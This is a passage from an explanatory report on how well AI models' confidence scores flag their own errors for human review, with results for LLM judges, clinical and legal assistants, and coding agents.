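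On RewardBench, JEV and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an expected calibration error of 0.01, and their confidence separated errors from correct verdicts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.875 and 0.883. Yet 21% of JEV's errors passed the 0.9 confidence threshold, compared with 53% of Gemini's. This is mainly because Gemini's stated confidence reached 0.9 on 94% of verdicts, which made the same threshold much looser for Gemini. A stricter threshold might give Gemini an escape rate similar to JEV's, provided its confidence takes enough distinct values near the top of the scale. The escape rate therefore depends on both the model and the threshold. Comparing the quality of two confidence signals requires equal coverage, meaning the same share of verdicts passes for each, but an operator checking a live system needs the escape rate at the threshold in use.

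The worse of two systems can also have the lower escape rate. On JudgeBench, 9 of JEV's 75 errors passed the threshold (12%), compared with 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 24 (25%). But GPT-6 Astra accepted more than twice as many verdicts, and its accepted error rate was 2.0%, compared with 6.5% for JEV. GPT-6 Astra's escape rate is imprecise because it is based on only 24 errors, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 12% to 45%.

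The test conditions may have made the stated confidences worse. Most of the reasoning models ran at low effort, and none could write out an explanation. Podolak and Verma's results suggest that more reasoning before the answer would have improved the ranking, but few operators would pay for that reasoning on millions of routine verdicts.

For legal work, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) defines a "high-confidence error rate" as the share of all cases, rather than of all errors, in which a system is wrong and rates its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2. If Meta AI had been wrong in half of the cases, 63% of its errors would have passed a threshold of 9. ChatGPT's rate was low even though its average confidence on the modern statutory cases was the highest reported, at 9.4 out of 10.

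### When the answer key is wrong

Li and colleagues also had the judges decide whether 3,000 short answers from HaluEval were supported by the evidence supplied with them. The escape rates were 45% for JEV, 85% for GPT-6 Astra and 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These high rates are probably due mostly to mistakes in the answer key.

A wrong label in the answer key makes a correct verdict look like an error, and a confident error if the judge was confident. Suppose a judge makes 20 real errors in 1,000 cases, 5 of them with high confidence, so the true escape rate is 25%. If the key is also wrong in 10 cases that the judge got right with high confidence, the measured rate becomes 15 out of 30, or 50%. The more accurate the judge, the larger the share of apparent errors that come from mistakes in the key.

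To measure this effect, a member of the research team re-graded every case in a subset of the data where JEV or GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the answer key, without seeing the key or the judges' verdicts. Among 240 HaluEval answers, JEV had 30 errors according to the original key and 10 after correction. GPT-6 Astra's count fell from 32 to 4. The corrected counts may be slightly too low, because the team re-graded only 20 other items, as controls, and so could have missed cases where both judges agreed with a wrong label.

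Bad labels cannot fully explain these results, though. Qwen3.5 gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to all 3,000 HaluEval answers, so its escape rate would be 100% whatever the answer key. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra and JEV disagreed on 69 items. The re-grading supported GPT-6 Astra on 57 of them and JEV on only one, so most of JEV's errors there are real.

Li and colleagues ran another test that needs no answer key. They showed the judges each RewardBench and JudgeBench pair twice, with the order of the two replies reversed the second time. Assuming one reply is better, a judge that prefers a different reply after the reversal must have been wrong in one of its two verdicts. The table shows how often a judge's preference changed, and how many of those changes involved pairs on which its first verdict had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

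| Model | Verdicts that changed | Changed despite confidence of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 0 |
| JEV | 95 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 187 | 131 |

JEV was less consistent than Gemini, but almost all of its changes were on pairs that a threshold of 0.9 would have escalated. Over half of Gemini's changes and 70% of Qwen's were on pairs that the threshold would have accepted. This supports the ranking in the main table, at least among these three models.

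### Misleading style and unsupported prose

JEV's good results depended on the style of the answers it judged. Li and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts from RM-Bench, a set of paired correct and incorrect answers, each written in three styles from concise to detailed with formatting. JEV chose the correct answer 85.4% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 76.6% of the time when the incorrect answer was more elaborate.

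The misleading pairs weakened the threshold more than they reduced accuracy. JEV was less confident on these pairs, and its coverage at the 0.9 threshold fell from 59% to 51%, but its escape rate rose from 16% to 22% and its accepted error rate from 3.9% to 10.0%. GPT-6 Astra's accepted error rate rose only from 3.6% to 4.9%. An operator who had tested JEV on plainly written answers would not have expected one in ten accepted verdicts to be wrong.

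Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have let far fewer errors through. When Li and colleagues averaged JEV's probabilities over both orders of each misleading pair, JEV was wrong on 52 of the 366 pairs with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.99, but on only 5 of the 354 pairs at 0.99 or above. However, the higher threshold would send 76% of the pairs to review.

No confidence threshold would have helped with longer prose that had no source to check it against. In this test, three judges read 200 chatbot responses and decided whether each contained a false or invented claim. Human annotators found such claims in half of the responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

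| Judge | Agreement with annotators | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 0.91 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 | 0.482 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 | 0.510 |

With an AUROC of about 0.5, the escape rate is close to the coverage. Coverage must have been high for GPT-5.4, because its average confidence of 0.96 is possible only if at least 60% of its verdicts were at 0.9 or above. An operator who looked only at the confidence scores would see mostly high values and little reason to check the verdicts.

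The annotators' labels come from the same project as the unreliable HaluEval key, and nobody re-graded this sample, so the judges may have been right more often than the table shows. The judges also had no search tools. When they had a source document and assessed summaries of it, agreement rose to about 69% for all three, and the AUROC rose to 0.69 for JEV and 0.72 for GPT-5.4. The two sets of texts differ in other ways, but judges may well need something to check a claim against before their confidence is very informative.

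### Would a second model catch what passes?

In the results so far, having another model check the accepted verdicts would have caught few confident errors. Across RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, JEV gave a confidence of 1.00 to 2,332 verdicts, about 51 of them wrong according to the original answer keys. GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per verdict, was right or wrong together with JEV on all but two of the 2,332, so it could have corrected at most two of those errors. Some of the 51 are probably mistakes in the keys. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors when applying scoring rubrics.

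Models from different companies can also share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, measuring each model's confidence by the agreement among its repeated answers. When GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer significantly more often than chance would predict. The same was true of GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, but the result for Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. On these shared errors, average agreement was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models, so a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped some of them. The result is only suggestive because the study used so few questions.

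How much two models' errors overlap depends on the task. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Sol with Perplexity's decision-only model, pplx, at all levels of confidence. Among the cases that at least one model got wrong, both were wrong in 13% when looking for statements that conflicted with a source text and in 50% when looking for contradictions within a text. A second model is thus most useful for tasks on which the first is already fairly good.

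### Why a low calibration error does not make a good filter

Operators seldom have counts like these for their own systems, and a published calibration error may be the only figure they can find. It is a poor substitute. The clearest way to see why is to take apart the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three parts:

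Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

With answers grouped into bins by confidence, the parts are

reliability = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × (average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin)²

resolution = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × (accuracy in bin − overall accuracy)²

uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

(With binned answers, the split is approximate, because confidence varies a little within each bin.)

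Reliability measures the same gap as ECE but squares it, and lower is better. Resolution, which ECE doesn't measure, is how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher is better. If resolution is zero, answers marked 95% are right no more often than answers marked 60%, and a threshold at any level lets through the same share of errors as of correct answers. Resolution is highest when every bin contains only right answers or only wrong ones, and it then equals uncertainty.

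The earlier example of 1,000 decisions had an ECE of 0.02, yet half of its errors passed the threshold. Its reliability term is excellent, at 0.8 × 0.0125² + 0.2 × 0.05² ≈ 0.0006. Its resolution is 0.8 × (0.9375 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.0056. Perfect confidence scores would have a resolution equal to the uncertainty term, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so these scores have only about 6% of the possible resolution.

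Alves and Vermeersch applied this split to several confidence signals for answers from the small model Gemma 2. Their results at a threshold of 0.5 also give escape rates. Coverage in the table is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that each signal accepted.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Coverage | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.012 | 98% | 91% |
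| Laya, a decision-only model | 0.07 | 0.029 | 92% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 judging the answer in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.029 | 87% | 60% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 79% | 44% |
| Classifier on Gemma's activations | 0.22 | 0.064 | 65% | 18% |

The best-calibrated signals let through the most errors. The classifier let through fewer partly because its scores were too low overall, so it accepted fewer answers. But the error rate among the answers it accepted was also lower, at 28% of the original rate, compared with 93% for stated confidence.

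Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to Gemma's average accuracy of about 80%. It took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, and most answers had the same value. When Alves and Vermeersch rescaled every signal using graded answers, all the ECEs fell to 0.02 or less, so calibration no longer distinguished the signals. Their Brier scores still differed, at 0.09 for the classifier and 0.15 for stated confidence, which was hardly better than the 0.16 that always reporting the average accuracy would have scored.

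These results come from one Gemma model with two billion parameters, compressed to run on less memory. SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a passage given to the model, supplied 98.5% of the test answers. On the 164 test answers from TruthfulQA, no signal was detectably better than the others. Larger models can do far better with stated confidence. GPT-6 Astra's had an AUROC of 0.91 on JudgeBench. But other small models have the same problem as Gemma. In the tests of them that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites, stated confidence failed a validity rating in every case.

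### One threshold on different material

A threshold has no fixed meaning, even when the signal has good resolution. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, tested JEV on 6,020 multiple-choice questions. Some came from WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and others from LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research. Li and colleagues used the same version of JEV, so the two sets of results can be compared. The table uses a threshold of 0.9, and its coverage and escape rates are computed from the published counts.

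| Task | Overall error rate | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 7.5% | 77% | 2.1% | 21% |
| WMDP, biology | 15% | 67% | 3.9% | 18% |
| JudgeBench | 21% | 39% | 6.5% | 12% |
| RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborate | 23% | 51% | 10.0% | 22% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 37% | 28% | 7.5% | 6% |
| LAB-Bench, questions on research papers | 60% | 11% | 38.1% | 7% |

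An accepted answer was about 18 times as likely to be wrong on the questions about research papers as on RewardBench. However, only 21 answers to the research-paper questions were accepted. Eight of them were wrong, and the 95% interval for that error rate runs from 21% to 59%. The difference between the two WMDP subjects is smaller but statistically significant, with hundreds of accepted answers in each subject.

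The escape rate mostly moves in the opposite direction from the accepted error rate. On harder tasks JEV was confident less often, so a smaller share of its errors passed the threshold, but the answers that did pass were wrong more often. An operator who tracked only the escape rate would think the threshold worked better on the research papers than on RewardBench. The accepted error rate alone would not show that a fifth of the errors on RewardBench never reached a reviewer. The misleading pairs from RM-Bench stand out because JEV did badly on them by both measures.

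Pooling different tasks hides this variation. JEV's ECE was a low 0.034 over all 6,020 questions, but it ranged from 0.033 to 0.193 on individual sets. The pooled AUROC of 0.82 is also inflated, as Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares point out, because it partly reflects higher confidence on the easier sets. A system that handles only one kind of question would not get this boost.

Liu and colleagues found the same with other models. Across the five decision-only models, differences between datasets explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and differences between models explained 15%. GPT-6 Luna did especially badly at finding statements that conflict with a source text. It flagged 70% of the texts that had no such statements, and at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95 it was wrong more often than right.

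A product's "confidence" number can add a further complication. TypeSafe returns one with each JEV verdict but does not publish the formula. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares worked out that it is almost certainly

confidence = (*p* − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*),

where *p* is the probability of the chosen option and *n* is the number of options. If an operator sets a threshold of 0.9 on this number, the chosen option needs a probability of 0.95 when there are two options, 0.925 when there are four, and 0.91 when there are ten. The same setting is thus stricter for a yes-or-no question than for a long list.

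Adjusting the scores using a few graded examples does not reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues fitted a standard rescaling of JEV's probabilities separately for RewardBench, HaluEval and JudgeBench, using 32 to 64 graded examples for each. The rescaling made the probabilities more extreme for RewardBench and less extreme for the other two. On new cases, the rescaled probabilities were better than the originals for HaluEval but worse for RewardBench and JudgeBench.

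The threshold an operator needs varies just as widely across benchmarks. Li and colleagues calculated, after the fact, how high JEV's threshold would have to be for a cascade to stay within half a percentage point of the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, the more expensive model. On RewardBench, JEV could decide everything alone. HaluEval required a threshold of 0.8, which sent 11% of the answers to GPT-6 Astra. JudgeBench required a threshold of 0.99, which sent 90% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra.

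## Do the most harmful errors pass as well?

An escape rate counts a mislabeled support ticket and a missed cancer as one error each. If severe errors pass a confidence threshold more often than minor ones, the escape rate makes the system look safer than it is. Very few studies have recorded both the severity of each error and the model's confidence in it. The best evidence comes from one radiology benchmark, where dangerous errors seem to have passed about as easily as other errors.

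Suppose, as an invented example, that a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Ten of the errors are severe and would cost $10,000 each if acted on. The other 90 would cost $100 each, so the possible harm is $109,000. Thirty of the 100 errors pass the threshold. The table shows the expected harm if severe errors pass at the same rate as the rest, more often, or less often.

| Escape rate of severe errors | Severe errors that pass | Minor errors that pass | Harm | Share of possible harm |
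|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 27 | $32,700 | 30% |
| 60% | 6 | 24 | $62,400 | 57% |
| 10% | 1 | 29 | $12,900 | 12% |

The last column is the severity-weighted escape rate, which is the cost of the confident errors divided by the cost of all errors. An operator who knows only that 30% of errors escape would expect $32,700 of harm. If 60% of the severe errors escape, the actual harm is nearly twice that.

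Measuring the severe rate takes a lot of data because severe errors are usually rare. If 6 of 10 severe errors pass, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from 31% to 83%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take about 90 severe errors, or 9,000 graded decisions if severe errors are as frequent as in this example.

### Severity measured without confidence

Most studies of error severity don't examine confidence. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how severe their errors were, and a model's error rate left about 65% of the variation in its severity profile unexplained. Mild errors were mostly failures to retrieve a fact, while 39% of severe ones were fabrications. Wang compared severity with accuracy, not with confidence,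 so the study doesn't show whether models are more confident in their fabrications.

For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 physicians judged the benefit or harm of possible medical actions in 100 clinical cases, producing 12,747 annotations. The study examines how often AI recommendations could cause harm, how severe the harm would be, how the systems compare with physicians, and whether teams of AI systems do better. None of this involves the systems' confidence, so the results can't show which harmful recommendations a confidence threshold would stop.

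In *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) collected 100 biomedical answers that were confident, wrong and capable of causing serious harm, such as recommending the ulcer drug cimetidine for lung cancer. Three existing filters, based on token probabilities or on agreement among repeated answers, blocked between 18% and 31% of them and would have let the rest reach the user. Because the answers were chosen for the model's confidence in them, the result doesn't show how often severe errors get past filters in general.

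Their own filter, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of a simpler baseline, blocked 96%. But they warn that it controls how often errors occur, not how severe they are. All the filters in the study aimed for an error rate of 2% among accepted answers. At that rate, 1,000 accepted answers would include 20 errors, which could mean $2,000 or $200,000 of harm with the costs in the example above.

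### Dangerous errors in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the severity of errors and the models' confidence together. The researchers built RadSaFE-200, which has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions with the cases described in text, and gave it to 34 open-weight models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters.

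Before any model ran, a board-certified radiologist labeled all 865 answer options. The radiologist rated 289 of them (33%) high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful clinical harm, delay or major mismanagement. The radiologist also labeled 85 options "unsafe", a stricter category for options that directly supported an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation.

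These labels depend a good deal on who assigns them. A second radiologist, who couldn't see the first one's labels, agreed on the high-risk label for only 60% of the options, while random labeling would have produced about 50% agreement. The second radiologist generally used a broader standard of risk, so the rates below might have been higher with their labels.

Confidence in this study means agreement among repeated answers, not a number the model stated. Most of the models answered each question 20 times. If *p* is the share of answers that went to a given option and *n* is the number of options, then

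confidence = 1 − *H* ÷ log(*n* + 1), where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

(The extra 1 allows for unusable answers.) Complete agreement gives a confidence of 1. On a question with four options, 19 matching answers out of 20 give 0.88, and 18 give just under 0.80.

Wind and colleagues define "dangerous overconfidence" as a wrong answer that is a high-risk or unsafe option and has a confidence of at least 0.80. They report it as a share of all answers. The last column shows this share divided by the share of all answers that were high-risk errors, which gives an approximate escape rate for dangerous errors.

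| Material given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence at 0.60 | At 0.80 | At 0.90 to 0.99 | Escape rate at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 67% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 62% |
| Clean evidence and a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 66% |
| Retrieved articles | 76.0% | 9.6% | 7.1% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 59% |
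| Report from a research agent | 78.1% | 10.3% | 9.1% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 78% |
| As much retrieved text as fits (32 models) | 73.2% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 56% |

The escape rates are approximate because the high-risk error rate uses a single answer from each model, while dangerous overconfidence uses the most common of the repeated answers.

Raising the threshold hardly helped. The rates at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 are identical because, with 20 answers, only complete agreement scores above 0.90. Without added material, the models gave the same dangerous answer every time in 7.5% of cases. No threshold on this signal could have stopped those errors without sending every answer to review.

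Wind and colleagues give no escape rate for all errors, but their average confidences suggest that dangerous errors were about as likely to pass as others. Without added material, confidence averaged 94.9% on right answers, 86.8% on wrong ones and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With the research agent's report, it averaged 90.6% on wrong answers and 93.0% on high-risk errors. In both cases, confidence was slightly lower on the rarer unsafe answers than on errors overall. So the 60% in the invented example is realistic as a rate for severe errors, but nothing in this study suggests that other errors passed only half as often.

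### What clean evidence changes

Clean evidence was a note, typically 32 words long, in which the radiologist explained why the correct answer was correct. It improved accuracy and reduced dangerous overconfidence in all 34 models. Because the radiologist knew the answer, these gains are the most that good source material could achieve, and no hospital could supply such notes for new cases.

The note prevented errors but didn't make the remaining ones easier to catch. Average confidence on high-risk errors was still 85.4%, and about the same share of them passed the threshold as before. Adding one distracting sentence to the note lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, but dangerous overconfidence rose by almost half, from 1.6% to 2.3%.

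The research agent's report is a more realistic test. The agent, a separate system, broke each question down, searched the medical reference site Radiopaedia and wrote up its findings, and every model received the same report. Accuracy was almost five points higher than with no added material, but the rate of dangerous overconfidence stayed at 8.0%. The rate fell in 14 models and rose in 18. In one chest case, 28 of the 34 models made a high-risk error unaided and only 6 did with retrieved articles, but all 34 did with the agent's report. A misleading report can evidently make many models wrong in the same way, and they then look more certain because their repeated answers agree.

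Combining models didn't solve the problem either. Wind and colleagues formed four teams of three models that decided by majority vote. They measured a team's confidence by calculating how often each model's repeated answers matched its most common answer, then averaging across the three models. Without added material, the share of high-risk errors with confidence above 0.80 ranged from 11 of 16 in a team of Qwen models to 15 of 15 in a team of Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1. These escape rates are exact because, for the teams, both counts refer to the same answers.

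These results all come from multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. The study included no images and none of the leading closed models. Stated confidence might also have separated the dangerous errors better than agreement did, as it separated right from wrong trivia answers in Meyer and colleagues' small test.

### When the right answer is missing

Patients' records are often incomplete, and a careful system should be less confident when it lacks information it needs. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Fails* with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Five models chose answers and stated their confidence. The researchers then replaced the correct option in every question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and scored only that choice as right.

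Their "unsafe confident error rate" is the share of all cases in which the model is wrong and its stated confidence is 0.8 or more. Dividing it by the overall error rate gives the escape rate. Each cell of the table shows the figure before and after the correct option was removed.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Unsafe confident errors | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% → 19% | 81% → 69% | 3% → 19% | 20% → 23% |
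| GPT-4o | 78% → 38% | 91% → 86% | 18% → 43% | 83% → 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% → 37% | 90% → 87% | 25% → 42% | 84% → 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% → 16% | 91% → 97% | 22% → 83% | 89% → 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% → 24% | 99% → 100% | 50% → 76% | 99% → 100% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy in the three OpenAI models, and it rose in the other two. GPT-5 adjusted the most, but its confidence dropped by only 12 points while its accuracy dropped by 64. Its escape rate barely changed, but it made so many more errors that its confident errors rose from 17 to 93 in 500 cases. GPT-4o's confident errors more than doubled even though its escape rate improved.

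GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" only half as often as GPT-4o did, but it was far less confident in its wrong answers, so a threshold of 0.8 would have sent most of them to review. However, the study's formula counts a confidence of exactly 0.8 as unsafe, while its discussion of the results counts only values above 0.8. If GPT-5 often stated exactly 0.8, its low rate of unsafe errors depends on which rule the researchers applied.

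The test is also harsher than its name suggests. The researchers deleted the correct answer but left the clinical details alone, so a model that knew the right treatment had enough information but couldn't select it. Choosing the next best option counts as a mistake, but it isn't quite the same as ignoring a gap in a patient's record.

In a separate test, the researchers kept the correct option and added notes warning that the case might be incomplete. They concluded that the notes did not meaningfully reduce confidence, and average confidence did change little. But with the strongest warning, GPT-4o's escape rate fell from 83% to 66%, and GPT-4o mini's from 84% to 51%. A small drop in average confidence can have this effect when many answers are just above the threshold.

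None of these results measures severity. The study calls every confident error "unsafe", whether it would have harmed a patient or only lost a student a mark.

### Agents that should have called a clinician

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* studies decisions instead of exam answers. Its 400 synthetic episodes cover tasks such as updating notes, replying to patients and routing calls to a nurse line. In each episode, the agent had to choose whether to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a person, and then state its confidence. The researchers varied the episodes by deleting a key fact, adding an outdated summary, introducing a contradiction or revealing a warning sign after the request.

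The table shows results on the 320 test episodes, 100 of which required escalation. The agents were prompted to check for such problems and told that missing an escalation was worse than escalating unnecessarily.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | Required escalations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48 | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 48% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.77 | 46% |
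| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.67 | 32% |

The agents were about as confident in their wrong decisions as in their right ones. In one episode, a patient disclosed active suicidal thoughts after a visit, but Qwen3 1.7B still drafted a note recording improvement, with 0.90 confidence. In another, a request for extra potassium conflicted with a new test showing a high potassium level. Gemma described the danger but then declined the task with 0.95 confidence, so nobody was alerted.

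The researchers also tried a policy that overrode the agent's choice when its confidence was low. They scored each correct decision about whether to escalate as +1, each unnecessary escalation as −1 and each missed escalation as −5, and tuned the policy on 80 other episodes. The tuned policy changed none of the five models' actions.

The scoring suggests that a higher confidence threshold could have helped despite this result. Escalating all 320 episodes would have earned (100 − 220) ÷ 320 = −0.375 points per episode. Qwen3 1.7B earned −0.82 and Llama −0.69, so even a threshold high enough to escalate everything would have improved their scores. The search probably didn't include thresholds high enough for models this confident. Still, the result shows that a policy can look like a safeguard and never intervene.

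A controller that combined stated confidence with rules for spotting contradictions, missing facts and warning signs in the text reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but it also escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that didn't require escalation. Confidence added nothing to this gain, since the rules alone scored as well as the combination for four models and better for Qwen3.5 9B. The rules depended on exact wording, though, and matched all 30 of their trigger phrases but none of the 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath".

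The study doesn't count errors by confidence level, so its results can't be converted to escape rates. One author also decided which actions were correct, without review by clinicians, and the largest model tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Confident errors in legal answers

The legal audit in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* does allow a conversion. It gave three assistants 60 Indian contract-law cases and asked for a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

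| Assistant | Errors | Errors at confidence 9 or 10 | Share of all cases | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 64% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 100% |

Confident errors, as a share of all cases, were almost five times as common for Meta AI as for ChatGPT, mostly because ChatGPT made fewer errors overall. More than half of ChatGPT's seven errors would have passed a confidence threshold of 9, although with so few errors the 95% interval runs from 25% to 84%. The threshold would have stopped none of Meta AI's errors.

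The assistants did worst on ten cases about specific performance (a court order to carry out a contract), where a 2018 amendment had changed Indian law. ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. In one case, a buyer wanted to recover the cost of hiring someone else to complete a contract. The law requires 30 days' written notice first, but Perplexity invented a 7-day period for the seller to put things right. The prompt told the assistants to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have encouraged confidence.

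Nobody graded how much harm these errors would do. Acting on a wrong notice period could lose a client's claim, while some of the other errors might never matter outside an exam.

### Do people catch these errors?

The legal audit included a survey of 380 Indian law students, which asked about their experience and habits but didn't test whether they could spot an error. About 79% reported having come across a fabricated citation. Those who had seen several rated their habit of checking citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The researchers suggest that bad experiences may teach students to check, but it's equally possible that students who check less notice fewer fabricated citations.

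Better evidence comes from a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) and AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) describe. In the trial, 127 law students did legal tasks with a tool that retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Work done with the retrieval tool contained about as many invented facts or sources as work done without AI, but o1-preview introduced new ones. The students evidently failed to remove some of them, though the trial didn't record how confident the model sounded.

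Practicing lawyers miss such errors too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, some by lawyers and some by people representing themselves, and the number grew each year. The researchers also tested AI checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best checker, an agent running GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that roughly six in ten of its flags were false alarms, which a lawyer would have to sort through to find the real errors.

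A citation can also make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's answer. Seeing the model's answer led to almost five beneficial changes for every harmful one. Physicians resisted wrong answers 92% of the time when they saw no support in the cited sources, but only 35% of the time when they judged that at least one source supported the answer. They rated the sources themselves, so part of this gap may reflect cases where the wrong answer already seemed plausible to them. Even so, experts may not catch the errors sent to them for review.

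## Do AI agents notice that their own work has failed?

Most of the errors counted so far were wrong answers to single questions. An agent's work is harder to judge because it takes many steps, and each one builds on the last. Consider a hypothetical 50-step task that any mistake ruins. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the task succeeds 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 98%, it succeeds 36.4% of the time. An agent that believes the first figure for each step when the second is true would therefore overestimate its chance of completing the task by about 24 percentage points.

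Real agents can fix their mistakes, so their odds are usually better than this, but they often work with partial evidence. If an agent invents a setting for a software tool, the tool may return something misleading, and later steps will rely on it. Often nothing outside the run signals a problem until the task ends, and by then the finished product may look fine. For example, a patch that fails its tests can still be tidy code that changes roughly the right files.

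### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues measured how well agents judge software patches. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose fixes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks in runs of up to about 15 minutes, and tests determined whether their patches worked.

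Other agents built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. One saw only the task and the code, before any work began. Another saw the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. A third reviewed the finished patch, and a fourth reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs first. Each cell of the table gives the average estimate, followed by the AUROC of the estimates.

| Point of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
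|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% of steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% of steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, bug-hunting review | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
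| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Ordinary reviewers overestimated the success rate by 34 to 55 percentage points. They were also barely better than chance at ranking working patches above failing ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. The poor ranking is the worse problem for oversight, because rescaling the estimates can't fix it. Gemini's reviewers gave most patches a close to 100% chance of working, but only about a fifth of those patches worked.

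Under ordinary review, 72% of the failed patches got an estimate of 0.7 or more, which is the escape rate at a threshold of 0.7. The accepted error rate would also have been high. Across the three models, 216 of 300 patches failed (also 72%). Even if all 84 working patches had passed the threshold, about 65% of the accepted patches would have been broken, so the filter would have helped an operator very little.

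Overconfidence was much more common than underconfidence. Across all methods, 62% of estimates for failed patches were 0.7 or higher, while 11% of estimates for working patches were below 0.3.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks by chance of success better than ordinary reviews of the finished patches did, although the agents making them had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it saw a risk of not knowing the exact name of a setting. The reviewer thought the finished patch's logic was sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

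The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the three differences is statistically significant, and all three would point the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

### Doubt that carries no information

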